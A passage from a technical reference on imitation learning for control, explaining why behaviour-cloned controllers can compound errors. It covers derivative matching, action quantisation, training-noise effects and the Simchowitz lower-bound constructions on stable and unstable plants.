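Their analysis generalises the expert-loop form and assumes that the expert's loop is incrementally stable. This means that if the clone's action errors never exceed d, the state stays within γ(d) of where it would have been without them, where γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0. For a linear loop, γ(d) is J‖B‖d. They then show that the clone stays within ε of the expert's run if the two policies differ by at most γ⁻¹(ε) in every state within ε of that run, provided the errors are also small enough for the stability assumption to hold. While the clone is within ε of the run, its errors are too small to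 push it further away than that. For a linear plant, the requirement reduces to the small-gain bound above.

Recordings cover only the centre line of the tube. To estimate the error elsewhere, Pfrommer and colleagues expand it as a Taylor series around the expert's run:

error on the clone's run ≤ error on the expert's run + (derivative of the error) × E + terms of order E²

Behaviour cloning minimises only the first term on the right. TaSIL adds a penalty for mismatched derivatives, up to some order p. For a linear policy the first derivative is the gain matrix, so the penalty acts directly on Δ. A single recorded derivative of a linear expert gives all of K, including how it acts on directions outside the demonstrated subspace.

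The order p that the theory requires depends on how fast γ(d) shrinks as d approaches zero:

- If γ(d) shrinks like d^(1+r) for some r above 0, matching the actions is enough. Once the largest action error on the expert's run is below a threshold, the distance between the runs is at most a constant times that error to the power 1 + r.
- If γ(d) shrinks like d^(1/r) for some r of at least 1, the clone must match derivatives up to an order p with p + 1 > r. The distance is then at most a constant times the largest mismatch, in actions or derivatives, to the power 1/r.

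A linear loop has r = 1 in the slower case, so it requires the first derivative. The distinction also affects how much data the clone needs. If the family of candidate policies contains the expert, the number of demonstrations that is enough for an accuracy of ε grows roughly like ε^(−r) in the slower case. Halving the distance between the runs then takes about twice as many demonstrations for r = 1 and four times as many for r = 2. When γ(d) shrinks like d², it takes only about 1.4 times as many.

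If the expert is a neural network, standard software can compute the derivatives. For other experts, Pfrommer and colleagues approximate them by asking for the expert's actions in states slightly displaced from the recorded ones. With n state variables, n displacements in independent directions are enough to approximate the first derivative. This requires no new runs of the plant, but the expert has to give actions for states it never visited. A model predictive controller can do this, but a pilot could hardly report how the elevator command would change if the pitch angle were a hundredth of a degree larger.

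#### Experiments with derivative matching

Pfrommer and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial plant with ten state variables and ten actions. Under the expert, the state shrinks by 5% per step. A sustained action error of size d displaces the state by up to γ(d) = 5d^ν, and the researchers varied the exponent ν from 0.05 to 3. An action error of 0.01 can displace the state by 0.000005 when ν is 3, by 0.05 when ν is 1 and by 0.5 when ν is 1/2. They trained each clone on 20 demonstrations of 100 steps.

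The theory guarantees success for ν above 1 when the clone matches only actions, above 1/2 when it also matches first derivatives, and above 1/3 when it matches second derivatives too. In the experiment, performance began to deteriorate around these values. This is good evidence that the theory describes the mechanism correctly, although the researchers built the plant to satisfy the theory's assumptions.

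The next experiments used simulated walking and running robots, with neural network experts trained by reinforcement learning. Adding first derivatives let behaviour cloning reach a given performance with fewer demonstrations on all the harder tasks. With them, it nearly matched or exceeded DAgger and DART, a noise-injection method, on every task. On a simple swimming task, where the expert was very robust, ordinary behaviour cloning was already close to the expert. The results go beyond the theorem in one respect: the theorem assumes smooth policies, but the experts used units whose derivatives jump.

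Approximate derivatives also worked. For two robots with 17 state variables, one random displacement of size 0.01 per recorded state gave results on par with exact derivatives. Robots with 111 and 376 state variables continued to benefit from more displacements, and the researchers tried up to 50. One displacement can be enough for a robot with few state variables because the direction varies between recorded states, and a network's derivatives in neighbouring states are related.

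Derivative matching targets the change in states that the clone's own errors cause. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) extends it into a method that is also meant to be safe and to tolerate other shifts in the distribution of states.

### Why discrete actions are easier

Results from reinforcement learning theory are often more reassuring than the recursions above, because they concern discrete actions, such as a move in a board game or the next word in a text. Suppose that at each step on the expert's path, the clone chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε. As long as every action has matched, the clone is in exactly the same state as the expert and no error has accumulated. The probability of a first mismatch somewhere in T steps is at most Tε. If each step costs between 0 and 1, a mismatch can add at most T to the total. The expected extra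 cost is therefore at most

T²ε

Simchowitz and colleagues trace this argument to Ross and Bagnell's 2010 work. The bound grows quadratically with the length of the run, which can be serious. With ε = 0.0001, it is 1 out of a possible 100 for a run of 100 steps, but 100 out of a possible 1,000 for a run of 1,000 steps. This is still far milder than exponential growth, and the bound holds even if the plant is unstable. Instability does no harm before the first mismatch, and the argument already assumes the worst after that.

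Foster, Block and Misra improved on this in 2024 by changing the loss. Their clone assigns a probability to every action, and the fit maximises the total log-probability of the recorded actions. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, explain why this log-loss suits long runs. The probability of a whole trajectory is a product of the policy's probabilities and the plant's. The plant's factors are the same for every candidate policy, so maximising the probability of the actions also maximises the probability of entire trajectories. If the set Π of candidate policies is finite and contains a deterministic expert, the extra cost after n demonstrations is at most a constant times

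T log|Π| / n

The total cost can reach T, so the bound on the clone's excess cost is the same fraction of that maximum for any run length. If the clone uses a separate policy for every step, log|Π| grows in proportion to T, and the bound again grows quadratically with T. For an expert that randomises, the bound is T√(log|Π|/n), which shrinks more slowly with extra data.

Both arguments rely on the clone matching the expert's action exactly most of the time, which generally does not happen when actions are continuous. A clone with gain −0.3001 instead of −0.3 chooses the wrong action in every state except the target, so ε is 1 and the quadratic bound exceeds the largest possible cost. The log-loss argument also fails, because it compares the probabilities the policies assign to the same actions. Two deterministic policies that choose slightly different actions have no action in common, so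 the comparison treats them as completely different.

Simchowitz and colleagues show that more data does not remove the problem. They consider learning a 1-Lipschitz function on the interval from 0 to 1 from n exact samples. The function's values at any two points differ by at most the distance between the points, so the samples determine it to within an error of order 1/n. Between samples, it can still take a continuum of values, and the expected proportion of points where the learner's guess is exactly right is zero for every n. This result does not apply to a linear expert, because a few exact records determine its whole gain matrix, but it does apply to a general nonlinear expert.

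Treating close actions as equal would make matches possible again, but the argument would no longer account for the small errors that remain. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that these errors can compound exponentially.

### Rounding actions to a finite set

Many recent robot policies have discrete actions because they use transformers, the type of network behind language models. Transformers predict symbols from a finite list, so engineers *quantise* the actions, replacing each one with a nearby representative. The simplest quantiser divides the range of each action variable into equal bins. Others learn their representatives from the recorded actions.

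Quantisation makes the log-loss usable, but the rounding error stays however much data there is. The recordings show how the plant responded to the expert's original actions, whereas in operation it receives the rounded ones. Cao and Xie ask when this difference compounds. They make two assumptions:

1. *The plant is stable along the expert's runs.* This is exponential incremental stability, applied to pairs of runs that share the same random disturbances. The assumption compares the actions that the plant receives, so an unstable plant does not qualify merely because the expert stabilises it.
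2. *The policies are smooth in a probabilistic sense.* If the clone has drifted a distance r from the expert's path, it can still choose exactly the action that it would have chosen on the path, except with a probability of at most κ(r), where κ is a linear function.

The smoothness condition interrupts the feedback that drives compounding. In the linear example, any drift changes the clone's next action by a proportional amount. Under the smoothness condition, a small drift usually leaves the next action unchanged. If the rounding error is ε_q, the stable plant drifts by at most a constant times ε_q. The chance that this drift alters an action somewhere in T steps is then of order Tε_q, and such a change can cost at most T. For an expert that randomises, Cao and Xie obtain a total loss of reward of order

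T√(log|Π|/n) + T²ε_q

The rounding term is quadratic in the length of the run, much like the discrete bound.

A policy that adds Gaussian noise to its actions is smooth in this sense. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, shifting the mean action by 0.01 changes the chosen action with only about 4% probability. Cao and Xie use the same idea without quantisation. On a plant that meets their stability assumption, a smooth random clone loses reward of order T times its on-expert error, so the loss does not grow exponentially. When the expert is deterministic, however, the noise itself counts as on-expert error. Reducing the noise lowers this error but makes κ steeper.

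A deterministic policy cannot meet the condition as stated unless it is constant over whole regions, so Cao and Xie relax the condition to ignore action differences below a small multiple of ε_q. With equal bins, an L-Lipschitz expert meets the relaxed condition for small drifts, because nearby states lead to nearby actions and rounding adds at most 2ε_q to their difference. Keeping the clone's drift small enough for this to hold puts a limit on L. If the plant turns a sustained action difference d into a state difference of at most gd, the limit implies that Lg is below 1.

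This small-gain condition is strict because it limits the expert's whole response to the state, whereas the earlier one limited only the clone's gain error. In the stable one-variable plant with A = 0.9, g is 10, so the expert's gain must be smaller than 0.1 in absolute value. This excludes the expert with gain −0.4 in the first table of this reference. The guarantee for deterministic experts therefore covers low-gain controllers on stable plants, but not controllers that stabilise unstable plants.

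#### Learned quantisers

A learned quantiser can be accurate on average and still violate the smoothness condition, because it may map two similar actions to very different representatives. If this happens only for actions the expert rarely takes, the average rounding error stays small, but a slight drift can still bring the clone to a state where the rounded action jumps.

Cao and Xie prove that, even with a stable plant and a deterministic Lipschitz expert, an average rounding error of order ε_q on the expert's run can reduce the reward by a constant fraction of T, however small ε_q is. In their example, the policy is the expert itself with rounded actions, so unlimited data would not help. With Gaussian noise in the plant, the lost fraction can still be of order 1/|log ε_q|, in which case reducing the rounding error from 0.01 to 0.0001 would only halve the loss.

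They recommend equal bins for this reason, especially when the expert is deterministic. As practical support, they cite a 2025 robot policy by Pertsch and colleagues that bins the frequency components of an action sequence and outperformed learned quantisers. A single comparison between complete systems is weak evidence for the mechanism, but the theoretical counterexample is clear.

Cao and Xie also propose a method that does not need the smoothness condition. It learns a model of the plant along with the policy, runs the policy on the simulated states and sends the resulting actions to the real plant. The policy receives no real states after the start, so it cannot respond badly to real drift. This reduces the rounding term from T²ε_q to Tε_q, which matches the growth in their lower bound. However, the plant must be stable, because the controller cannot correct real deviations, and the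 model must be accurate over the whole run.

### Noise from the training procedure

The errors discussed so far come from limited data or rounded actions. Fitting adds errors of its own. Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of data, so the weights keep fluctuating even when the fit is good. Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, studied how these fluctuations affect a clone in operation.

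The experiments were designed to make cloning as easy as possible. The main task was to control Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. The simulator and the expert were both deterministic, and the clone's network was large enough to represent the expert exactly. The data consisted of 1,000 expert runs of 1,000 steps each, 900 for training and 100 for validation. During training, the current clone was repeatedly run from the same 20 starting conditions.

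The validation loss decreased smoothly while the reward jumped up and down. From one weight update to the next, the reward could change by more than half of its maximum while the loss changed by less than 1% of its range. Good and bad clones could have very similar weights. When Block and colleagues moved the weights a small distance from a checkpoint, the reward could change at least 20,000 times as much as the weights, compared with about 50 times for the loss. An engineer who picks the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss could therefore easily pick a clone that falls over.

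The error recursion shows how this can happen in principle. In a one-variable loop where deviations would otherwise neither grow nor shrink, gain errors of +0.01 and −0.01 have the same squared action error on the expert's states. But over 1,000 steps, the first multiplies a deviation by about 21,000 and the second reduces it to less than a ten-thousandth of its size. Block and colleagues similarly prove that for some clones the loss of reward grows exponentially with the length of the run, while others with equally small fitting errors do well. They suggest that training noise keeps moving the weights between these two groups.

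Linear growth probably does not fully explain the effect in the walker. The researchers did not find this effect in simulations of two-dimensional linear plants at the edge of stability, but they reproduced it in a system where performance drops suddenly once the weights move too far from their ideal values. A walking robot has such drops because its feet hit the ground and it can overbalance.

#### Remedies for training noise

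More data did not remove the swings, which persisted even when every update used new expert runs. Standard regularisation did not remove them either, and some forms of it made the clone worse. Raising the weight penalty from 0.1 to 0.3 widened the swings. Adding noise of scale 0.01 to the training data lowered the best reward of the default network from 1.00 to 0.85 of the expert's, and noise of scale 0.05 lowered it to 0.38. A possible reason comes from the linear case, where adding noise of variance σ² to the recorded states without correcting the actions shrinks the fitted gains exactly as a weight penalty of λ = σ² does, so the clone reacts too weakly to deviations.

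Larger batches and a faster reduction of the learning rate (the size of each weight update) did help, but both made training more expensive. The most effective remedy was to average the weights over the course of training. After every update, the averaged weights θ̃ move a small fraction γ towards the current weights θ:

θ̃ ← (1 − γ)θ̃ + γθ

The engineer then deploys the averaged network. The table gives results from Block and colleagues, with rewards as fractions of the expert's reward. The swing is the range of rewards during the middle half of training, and each value is a median over three random seeds.

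| Task and clone | Swing | Swing with averaging | Final reward | Final reward with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, feedforward network | 0.19 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Walker2d, transformer | 0.56 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Walker2d, transformer, 500 demonstrations, constant learning rate | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Walker2d, feedforward network, 10 demonstrations | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
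| Hopper, feedforward network | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Humanoid, feedforward network | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With plenty of data and a learning rate that falls to zero, the final clone performs as well as the expert even without averaging, so the swings are mainly a risk for people who stop training early or keep the learning rate high. The results with 10 demonstrations show that averaging cannot replace missing demonstrations. The size of the effect depends on the task. Hopper, a one-legged robot, behaves much like the walker, while the humanoid hardly shows the problem despite having far more state variables. In an independent check, Pfrommer found the effect benign for a simulated quadcopter, whose motion is smooth.

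## Why a stable plant and a stable expert are not enough

A cloned controller can fail even when the plant, unlike a walking robot, settles without a controller and the expert's closed loop is also stable. Simchowitz and colleagues prove this by constructing smooth, noise-free problems that have both properties, but in which the clone's error in operation exceeds its error on the expert's states by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run.

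### Two plants with identical recordings

The construction starts from a pair of linear plants, each with its own expert. Both have two state variables and two actions, and B is the identity. A parameter μ, above 0 and at most 1/2, sets all the entries:

| Matrix | Rows for any μ | Rows for μ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ | (1 + μ, 1.5μ) and (−1.5μ, 1 − 2μ) | (1.4, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.2) |
| K₁ | (−1 − μ, −1.5μ) and (1.5μ, 0) | (−1.4, −0.6) and (0.6, 0) |
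| A₂ | (−1 + μ/4, 1.5μ) and (0, 1 − 2μ) | (−0.9, 0.6) and (0, 0.2) |
| K₂ | (1 − μ/4, −1.5μ) and (0, 0) | (0.9, −0.6) and (0, 0) |

With μ = 0.4, both plants are stable without control. A₁ has the eigenvalue 0.8 twice, and A₂ has the eigenvalues −0.9 and 0.2. The two expert loops are the same matrix:

A₁ + K₁ = A₂ + K₂ = diag(0, 0.2)

In a single step, each expert therefore removes a deviation on the first axis and reduces one on the second axis to a fifth of its size.

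Suppose every demonstration starts on the second axis. From (0, 1), both plants pass through (0, 0.2) and (0, 0.04), and both experts apply the actions (−0.6, 0), (−0.12, 0) and (−0.024, 0). The recordings are identical because the two plants share the second column of A, the two experts share the second column of K, and both runs stay on the axis. More or longer demonstrations of this kind do not reveal which plant produced them.

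The recordings fix the second column of the clone's gain matrix at (−0.6, 0) and leave the first column, (a, b), free. The clone's closed loop has eigenvalues 1.4 + a and 0.2 on plant 1, and −0.9 + a and 0.2 on plant 2, so b does not affect stability. The loop is stable on plant 1 for a between −2.4 and −0.4, and on plant 2 for a between −0.1 and 1.9. These ranges do not overlap, so every linear clone that reproduces the recordings destabilises at least one of the plants.

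| Controller | First column (a, b) | Matches the recordings | Spectral radius on plant 1 | Spectral radius on plant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | No | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Expert of plant 1 | (−1.4, 0.6) | Yes | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| Expert of plant 2 | (0.9, 0) | Yes | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Minimum-norm clone | (0, 0) | Yes | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Best compromise | (−0.25, 0) | Yes | 1.15 | 1.15 |

The minimum-norm clone, which least squares selects, is stable on plant 2 but multiplies a deviation on the first axis of plant 1 by 1.4 at every step. A deviation of 0.001 grows past 1 after 21 steps. The best choice for limiting the damage in the worse case is a = −0.25, midway between the two stable ranges. That clone is unstable on both plants, and the same deviation grows past 1 after 50 steps. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that for every μ in the range, at least one plant multiplies deviations on the first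 axis by 1 + μ/4 or more per step. The exact rate of the best compromise is slightly higher, at 1 + 3μ/8.

The small-gain condition from the previous section is consistent with this. For these expert loops, J is 1.25, so the condition guarantees a stable clone if the gain error is below 0.8. The first columns of the two experts are about 2.4 apart, so every clone is at least 1.19 away from one of them.

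### Why a partial copy can be worse than none

The trouble on plant 1 comes from how the plant stabilises itself. Its first variable would grow by 40% a step on its own, but a positive deviation in it pushes the second variable below zero, which then pulls the first back down. Without control, a deviation of 1 in the first variable alone rises to about 1.7 and then dies out.

The expert for plant 1 does not rely on this internal feedback. One part of its action, −0.6 times the second variable, cancels the second variable's influence on the first. Another part, −1.4 times the first variable, stabilises the plant directly. The first variable is always zero in the recordings, so they contain only the cancellation. The minimum-norm clone copies this cancellation, which disables the plant's internal feedback, but has no stabilising term to replace it. On plant 2 the first variable settles by itself,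 so the same cancellation is harmless.

Even a small part of the copy does damage. Let a clone apply a fraction s of the demonstrated response to the second variable and take no other action. On plant 1 its largest eigenvalue is

0.8 + 0.6√s

This reaches 1 at s = 1/9, and the threshold is the same for every other μ. A clone that has learned half of the demonstrated response already multiplies deviations by 1.22 per step, so a better fit makes this clone's loop less stable.

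Applying no control would keep either plant stable, but it would not imitate the expert. In the state (0, 1), for example, it differs from the expert's action by 0.6. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that knowing a single controller that stabilises every candidate plant does not help here, because the learner cannot both use it and match the expert.

The *gap metric* of Zames and El-Sakkary is an older control-theory tool for judging whether one controller suits two plants. *Feedback Control and the Arrow of Time* (2008) describes two plants as close in the usual sense if a common controller can stabilise both and give similar closed-loop behaviour. *Probabilistic Robustness in the Gap Metric* (2025) defines the metric as a measure of how misaligned the plants' graphs are, where a plant's graph is the set of its possible input-output pairs. The metric is mainly used to guarantee robustness.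 *Scaled Relative Graph Separation for Unbounded Nonlinear Systems* (2026) states that, for nonlinear systems, a loop that is bounded on one plant stays bounded on another if the gap between the plants is small enough relative to a margin of the original loop.

The expert of plant 1 destabilises plant 2, so the gap between the plants must be too large for that expert's margin. The learner's problem comes from having to match the demonstrations as well as stabilise the plant, and the gap metric does not take the demonstrations into account. The large gap is not the cause, since the zero controller stabilises both plants.

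### Making an initial error unavoidable

The linear pair alone does not produce a failure. If a clone matches the expert exactly on the second axis, every run that starts on that axis stays there, with the first variable at zero. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore add a second task that the learner cannot solve exactly from any finite number of demonstrations, and they design it so that the clone's mistake puts the plant on the first axis.

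The full plant has k additional state variables, for a total of d = k + 2, and d action variables. Half of the runs start in a region away from the origin. There, the expert's action is τg(z) along the first axis, where z holds the k additional variables measured from the centre of the region, g is an unknown smooth function and τ is a small constant. The plant subtracts τg(z) from the action it receives. Under the expert, the two terms cancel, so the plant reaches the origin after one step and stays there. If the clone's action is off by e along the first axis, the plant lands on that axis about |e| from the origin. The linear pair then governs the motion, and the error can grow.

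Each demonstration from this region reveals g at one point. From n exact samples, the best achievable error is of order

ε_n = n^(−s/k)

where s is a whole number that measures the smoothness of the candidate functions. With s = 2 and four additional variables, ten thousand samples leave an error of order 0.01. The function g has to be nonlinear, because a learner could recover a linear one exactly from a few samples.

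The other half of the runs start close to the origin with the first variable at zero. They determine the clone's response in every direction except the first axis. A smooth nonlinear clone is nearly linear close to the origin, where its derivative takes the place of the gain matrix. The argument about the pair (a, b) applies to the first column of that derivative. No demonstration contains information about this column, because the runs that start far away are already at rest after one step. The result therefore holds even if the demonstrations are infinitely long.

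The construction joins the two regions smoothly with *bump functions*, which equal 1 near a chosen point and fall to 0 further away. A small τ keeps the nonlinear terms too weak to destabilise the plant. The plant also contains a second unknown sign, which slightly shifts the point where the clone's error puts the state. The points for the two signs differ by 2τ times the clone's action error. An unstable loop drives nearby runs apart, so a clone that happens to hold the plant near the origin for one sign cannot also do so for the other.

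### The lower bounds

The theorems concern what Simchowitz and colleagues call *simple* policies. A policy is simple if it meets three conditions:

- It has no memory. The action depends only on the present state, through the same rule at every step.
- Its mean action is smooth. The mean is L-Lipschitz, and its second derivatives are at most M in size.
- Any noise is independent of the state. The policy may add random deviations to the mean action, but their distribution is the same everywhere.

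Deterministic neural networks with smooth units meet these conditions, and so do policies that add Gaussian noise of fixed size. If two runs start from nearby states and receive the same random deviations, the deviations cancel when we subtract one run from the other, so the distance between the runs grows just as it would without noise.

**Theorem 1.** For any whole numbers k ≥ 1 and s ≥ 2, there is a family of problems with k + 2 state variables in which all plants and experts are deterministic and smooth, and all plants and expert loops are exponentially incrementally stable. The family has one fixed cost function, and two statements hold for every number of demonstrations n and every horizon H ≥ 2:

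1. Some learning method that returns only simple policies has an on-expert error of at most C₁ε_n on every problem in the family.
2. For every learning method that returns only simple policies with constants L, M ≥ 1, there is a problem in the family on which the clone's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at least C₂ · min(1.05^H ε_n, 1/(ML²)).

The constants C₁ and C₂ depend only on k and s. The on-expert error is the root-mean-square action error at each step, summed over the run. The full construction uses μ = 1/4, so 1 + μ/4 is 1.0625, rounded down to 1.05 in the theorem.

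The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for a run of 100 steps and about 17,000 for a run of 200. More demonstrations reduce ε_n only polynomially, so with s = 2 and k = 4, the learner needs about 17,000 times as many demonstrations to make up for 100 extra steps.

The cap 1/(ML²) is there because a policy with steep gains can stabilise both plants while departing only slightly from the demonstrations. At μ = 0.4, the gain matrix with rows (0, −0.56) and (−10, 0) gives spectral radii of 0.84 on plant 1 and 0.47 on plant 2. Its response on the second axis is only 7% weaker than the expert's, which leaves a little of the plant's internal feedback in place, and the entry of −10 amplifies that feedback. This clone is undesirable, since a deviation of 1 in the first variable produces one of more than 10 in the second a step later. With an entry of −100, the departure from the demonstrations could be about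 ten times smaller, so the error that the theorem can guarantee shrinks as steeper policies are permitted.

Theorem 2 shows that the high average cost is not due to just a few disastrous runs. In the same family, the expert's cost is exactly zero, but for every method that returns simple policies, there is a problem on which, with at least a fixed probability, the clone's cost reaches a constant times the minimum in Theorem 1. That probability depends only on k and s, so it does not shrink with more demonstrations or longer runs.

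Theorem 3 allows the noise to depend on the state. The mean action must still be smooth, and rare, extreme actions must not account for most of the noise. This larger class includes Gaussian policies whose spread varies with the state, and policies that choose at random between a few smooth rules. For sufficiently large n, the root-mean-square cost on the worst problem is at least a constant times

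min(1.05^H ε_n, ε_n^(1−q))

where q is positive and depends on the noise. If q were 1/4, an ε_n of 0.0001 could still grow exponentially, but the guaranteed growth would end at about 0.001. This is a weaker result than Theorem 1 because the cap shrinks as data accumulate, although more slowly than ε_n does. The root mean square also gives extra weight to rare runs with large errors, and those runs are where the compounding occurs in this case.

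All three theorems restrict the form of the finished policy but not how the learner finds it. They therefore cover methods that infer the expert's objective from the recordings, as well as offline reinforcement learning, which optimises a policy on fixed data. Knowing the cost function doesn't help the learner, because it is the same for every problem in the family. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that more complex policies have no advantage on the expert's own states. An engineer who compares policies by their error on held-out recordings therefore has no reason to prefer the complex ones, even if they do much better in operation.

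### How a policy can escape

Simchowitz and colleagues use a system with one state variable to show that each of the three conditions matters:

x(t+1) = ξρx(t) + u(t)

The learner is given ρ, which is above 1, but not the sign ξ, which is 1 or −1. The linear pair behaves similarly along the first axis, where the minimum-norm clone leaves multipliers of 1.4 and −0.9, also of opposite signs. The one-variable system is a harder case, because doing nothing does not stabilise it. For example, ρ could be 1.5 and the initial error 0.001.

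A smooth deterministic policy is approximately u = kx near the target, so each step multiplies the state by k + 1.5 or k − 1.5, depending on the sign. At least one of these factors has an absolute value of 1.5 or more. With the sign that gives the larger factor, the error exceeds 1 within 18 steps.

A time-varying policy can alternate between u = −1.5x and u = 1.5x. One of these actions cancels the plant's motion and sets the state to exactly zero, and the other multiplies the state by 3. The policy applies the wrong action at most once, so the error reaches at most 0.003 and then vanishes. A policy with memory can do better. It observes one step, calculates the plant's multiplier as (x(2) − u(1))/x(1), and cancels it from then on. This basic form of adaptive control also works when ρ is unknown.

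Noise that depends on the state can also avoid this problem. Suppose the policy chooses u = 1.5x or u = −1.5x with equal probability at each step, so its mean action is zero everywhere and therefore smooth. Each step has an even chance of setting the state to zero permanently, and otherwise the state triples. After t steps, the state is nonzero with probability 2^(−t), in which case it is 3^t times the initial error. The average size still grows by a factor of 1.5 per step. But if we cap each deviation at 1, the average never exceeds about 0.011, because very few runs stay nonzero long enough to become large. Simchowitz and colleagues call this the benevolent gambler's ruin, after the gambler who doubles or loses the whole stake on every bet and is certain to go broke. This effect is also the reason for the cap in Theorem 3. In this example, an initial error of ε gives a largest capped average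 of roughly ε^0.63, which shrinks more slowly than ε itself.

A deterministic policy without memory can escape only by giving up smoothness. It divides the distances from the target into rings, with boundaries at 1, 1/9, 1/81 and so on, and alternates between u = 1.5x and u = −1.5x from one ring to the next. If the sign is wrong in the current ring, the state triples at each step until it enters the next ring, where the sign is right. This takes at most two steps, so the error grows at most ninefold before it vanishes. The rings narrow towards the target, and the action jumps at each boundary.

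Versions of all these policies also work on the full construction. The rings, the cycle of three rules and the blocks of three actions executed without feedback all keep the trajectory error to the same order as the unavoidable regression error, whatever the horizon. The gambler's randomisation gives an error of order ε_n^(1−q). But the designer of these policies knows both candidate plants and is uncertain only about which one is real. The results prove that such policies exist, but they don't establish whether ordinary training would find one. For unstable plants with enough state variables, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no policy of any kind can avoid compounding errors.

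### Experiments on the construction

Simchowitz and colleagues also tested common cloning methods on the construction. They set μ = 1/8 to slow the divergence, gave the plant four state variables, and used plant 1 in all runs. The function g was a small network with random weights. They trained each method for 10,000 iterations on 8,192 demonstrations, then ran the clones for up to 32 steps from 16 starting states for each of five training seeds. Since the expert always keeps the first state variable at zero, they measured the largest value that variable reached during a run.

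For ordinary behaviour cloning with a squared loss, this measure rose during training while the validation loss fell. The linear pair suggests that this happens because an untrained network leaves the plant's internal feedback intact and training gradually removes it. A fully trained clone that takes no action along the first axis would multiply deviations by 1.125 per step, or about 34-fold in 30 steps.

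Random actions, chosen without regard to the state, kept the first variable smaller than every learned policy did. They disturbed the plant more at first, but their effects did not accumulate, because the plant is stable and random actions do not feed its deviations back into it. Applying no action at all also kept the first variable smaller than the learned policies did. This does not make random actions a good controller, because the measure ignores how well a policy imitates the expert.

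Three more elaborate methods had smaller errors than plain regression. The first was a diffusion policy, which generates each action by refining random noise in several steps, so that its randomness can vary with the state. The second was replica noising, a form of data augmentation with noise. The third, which worked best, was a diffusion policy that predicted blocks of four or eight actions and executed each block without observing the state partway through. With these blocks the error did not grow exponentially, which Simchowitz and colleagues attribute to the plant's stability during each block.

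The expert was deterministic, so the improvement from diffusion policies must have a cause other than the usual argument for them, which is that they can represent the several ways people perform a task. The experiments do not isolate that cause, because the diffusion policies differed from the plain networks in architecture and training as well as in their noise. All the runs also used plant 1, on which the minimum-norm clone is unstable. On plant 2 the same clone would have a multiplier of about −0.97 along the first axis, so plain regression might have done well there.

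### How far the result reaches

The theorems describe a worst case. For every method that returns simple policies, some problem in the family makes it fail, but the same method may succeed on the others, as the minimum-norm clone does on plant 2. The theorems also do not estimate how often real plants resemble plant 1. However, an expert that cancels an interaction between two variables and then controls one of them directly is a common design, and its recordings can easily omit the direct control if that variable never deviates. The plant is also not hard to control, since in every problem of the family a single action of moderate size can take it from any state to any other.

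The guaranteed growth is slow. Over 20 steps, 1.05^H reaches only 2.7, which an unfavourable constant C₂ could easily outweigh. Within the linear pair, the best compromise grows by at most 19% per step for any μ. The result therefore matters most for long runs, such as keeping an aircraft level for minutes at many decisions per second. A real clone may diverge much faster than the best compromise, as the minimum-norm clone does.

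Networks with rectified linear units, which are very common, fall formally outside Theorems 1 to 3 because their slopes jump. But a few jumps are not enough to escape the theorems' conclusions. The ring policy needs an unlimited number of jumps, ever closer to the target and with the right signs, and a squared-error fit to recordings that never leave the second axis does not favour this pattern.

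These theorems are consistent with the guarantees of Cao and Xie for rounded actions on stable plants, because the assumptions behind those guarantees exclude this construction. For deterministic experts, the guarantees require the product of the expert's steepness and the plant's sensitivity to be below 1. At μ = 0.4, a constant action error of 1 along the first axis eventually displaces plant 1 by 25 if nothing else acts on it, and the expert responds to a deviation on that axis with an action about 1.5 times as large, so the product is at least 38. Stability alone is a weak assumption when the plant reacts so strongly to sustained errors. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) tests stability empirically by injecting an action error at individual states and recording whether the deviation grows or shrinks.

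The most important assumption is that the learner does not know the plant. A learner that knew it could in principle avoid exponential growth by searching only among stabilising policies, as the previous section noted. In this example, even a crude model would be enough, because with a = −1.4 the loop on plant 1 remains stable for any upper left entry between 0.4 and 2.4, if the other entries are correct.

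The learner could also tell the two plants apart by observing one more step, provided it starts off the second axis. Without control, the state (1, 0) moves to (1.4, −0.6) on plant 1 and to (−0.9, 0) on plant 2. Even a learner that is not allowed to experiment on the plant would benefit from one demonstration that starts off the axis, because it would directly show the first column of the expert's gain matrix. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a more general guarantee for demonstrations that cover the state space widely enough, and it holds even if the plant is unstable without control.

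## Unstable plants and the demonstrations they require

More complex policies may avoid the lower bounds for stable plants, but they cannot always avoid such bounds when the plant is unstable without control. Simchowitz and colleagues prove this for a further family of problems, in which every expert stabilises its plant but the plants need not be stable on their own.

**Theorem 4.** Take any whole numbers k ≥ 1 and s ≥ 2 and any number of state variables d ≥ k, and let ε_n = n^(−s/k) as before. There is a family of smooth, deterministic problems and a fixed cost function such that two statements hold for every number of demonstrations n and every horizon H between 2 and ½e^(d/8):

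1. Some learning method has an on-expert error of at most C₁ε_n on every problem in the family.
2. For every method that learns only from the recordings, there is a problem on which the clone's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at least C₂ · min(2^H ε_n, 1).

The second statement applies to any clone, including one that has memory, jumps between actions or randomises, and its cap no longer shrinks for steep policies. With s = 2 and k = 4, halving ε_n takes four times as many demonstrations, while every extra step doubles the guaranteed error. With ten more steps, the learner therefore needs about a million times as many demonstrations to keep that error the same.

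Cloning an expert can succeed on some unstable plants without contradicting the theorem. For example, exact recordings that span the state space completely determine a linear expert. Cloning is difficult when no finite set of recordings determines the expert and the learner does not know how the plant will respond to the remaining error.

### Why guessing fails in many dimensions

The one-variable plant in the previous section was also unstable, yet several policies controlled it. They only had to find a sign, so they could try both possibilities. Theorem 4 does not cover that plant, because it requires H ≤ ½e^(d/8), and for d = 1 this limit is below 1. A run of two steps requires at least 12 state variables, a run of 100 steps requires 43, and a run of 1,000 steps requires 61.

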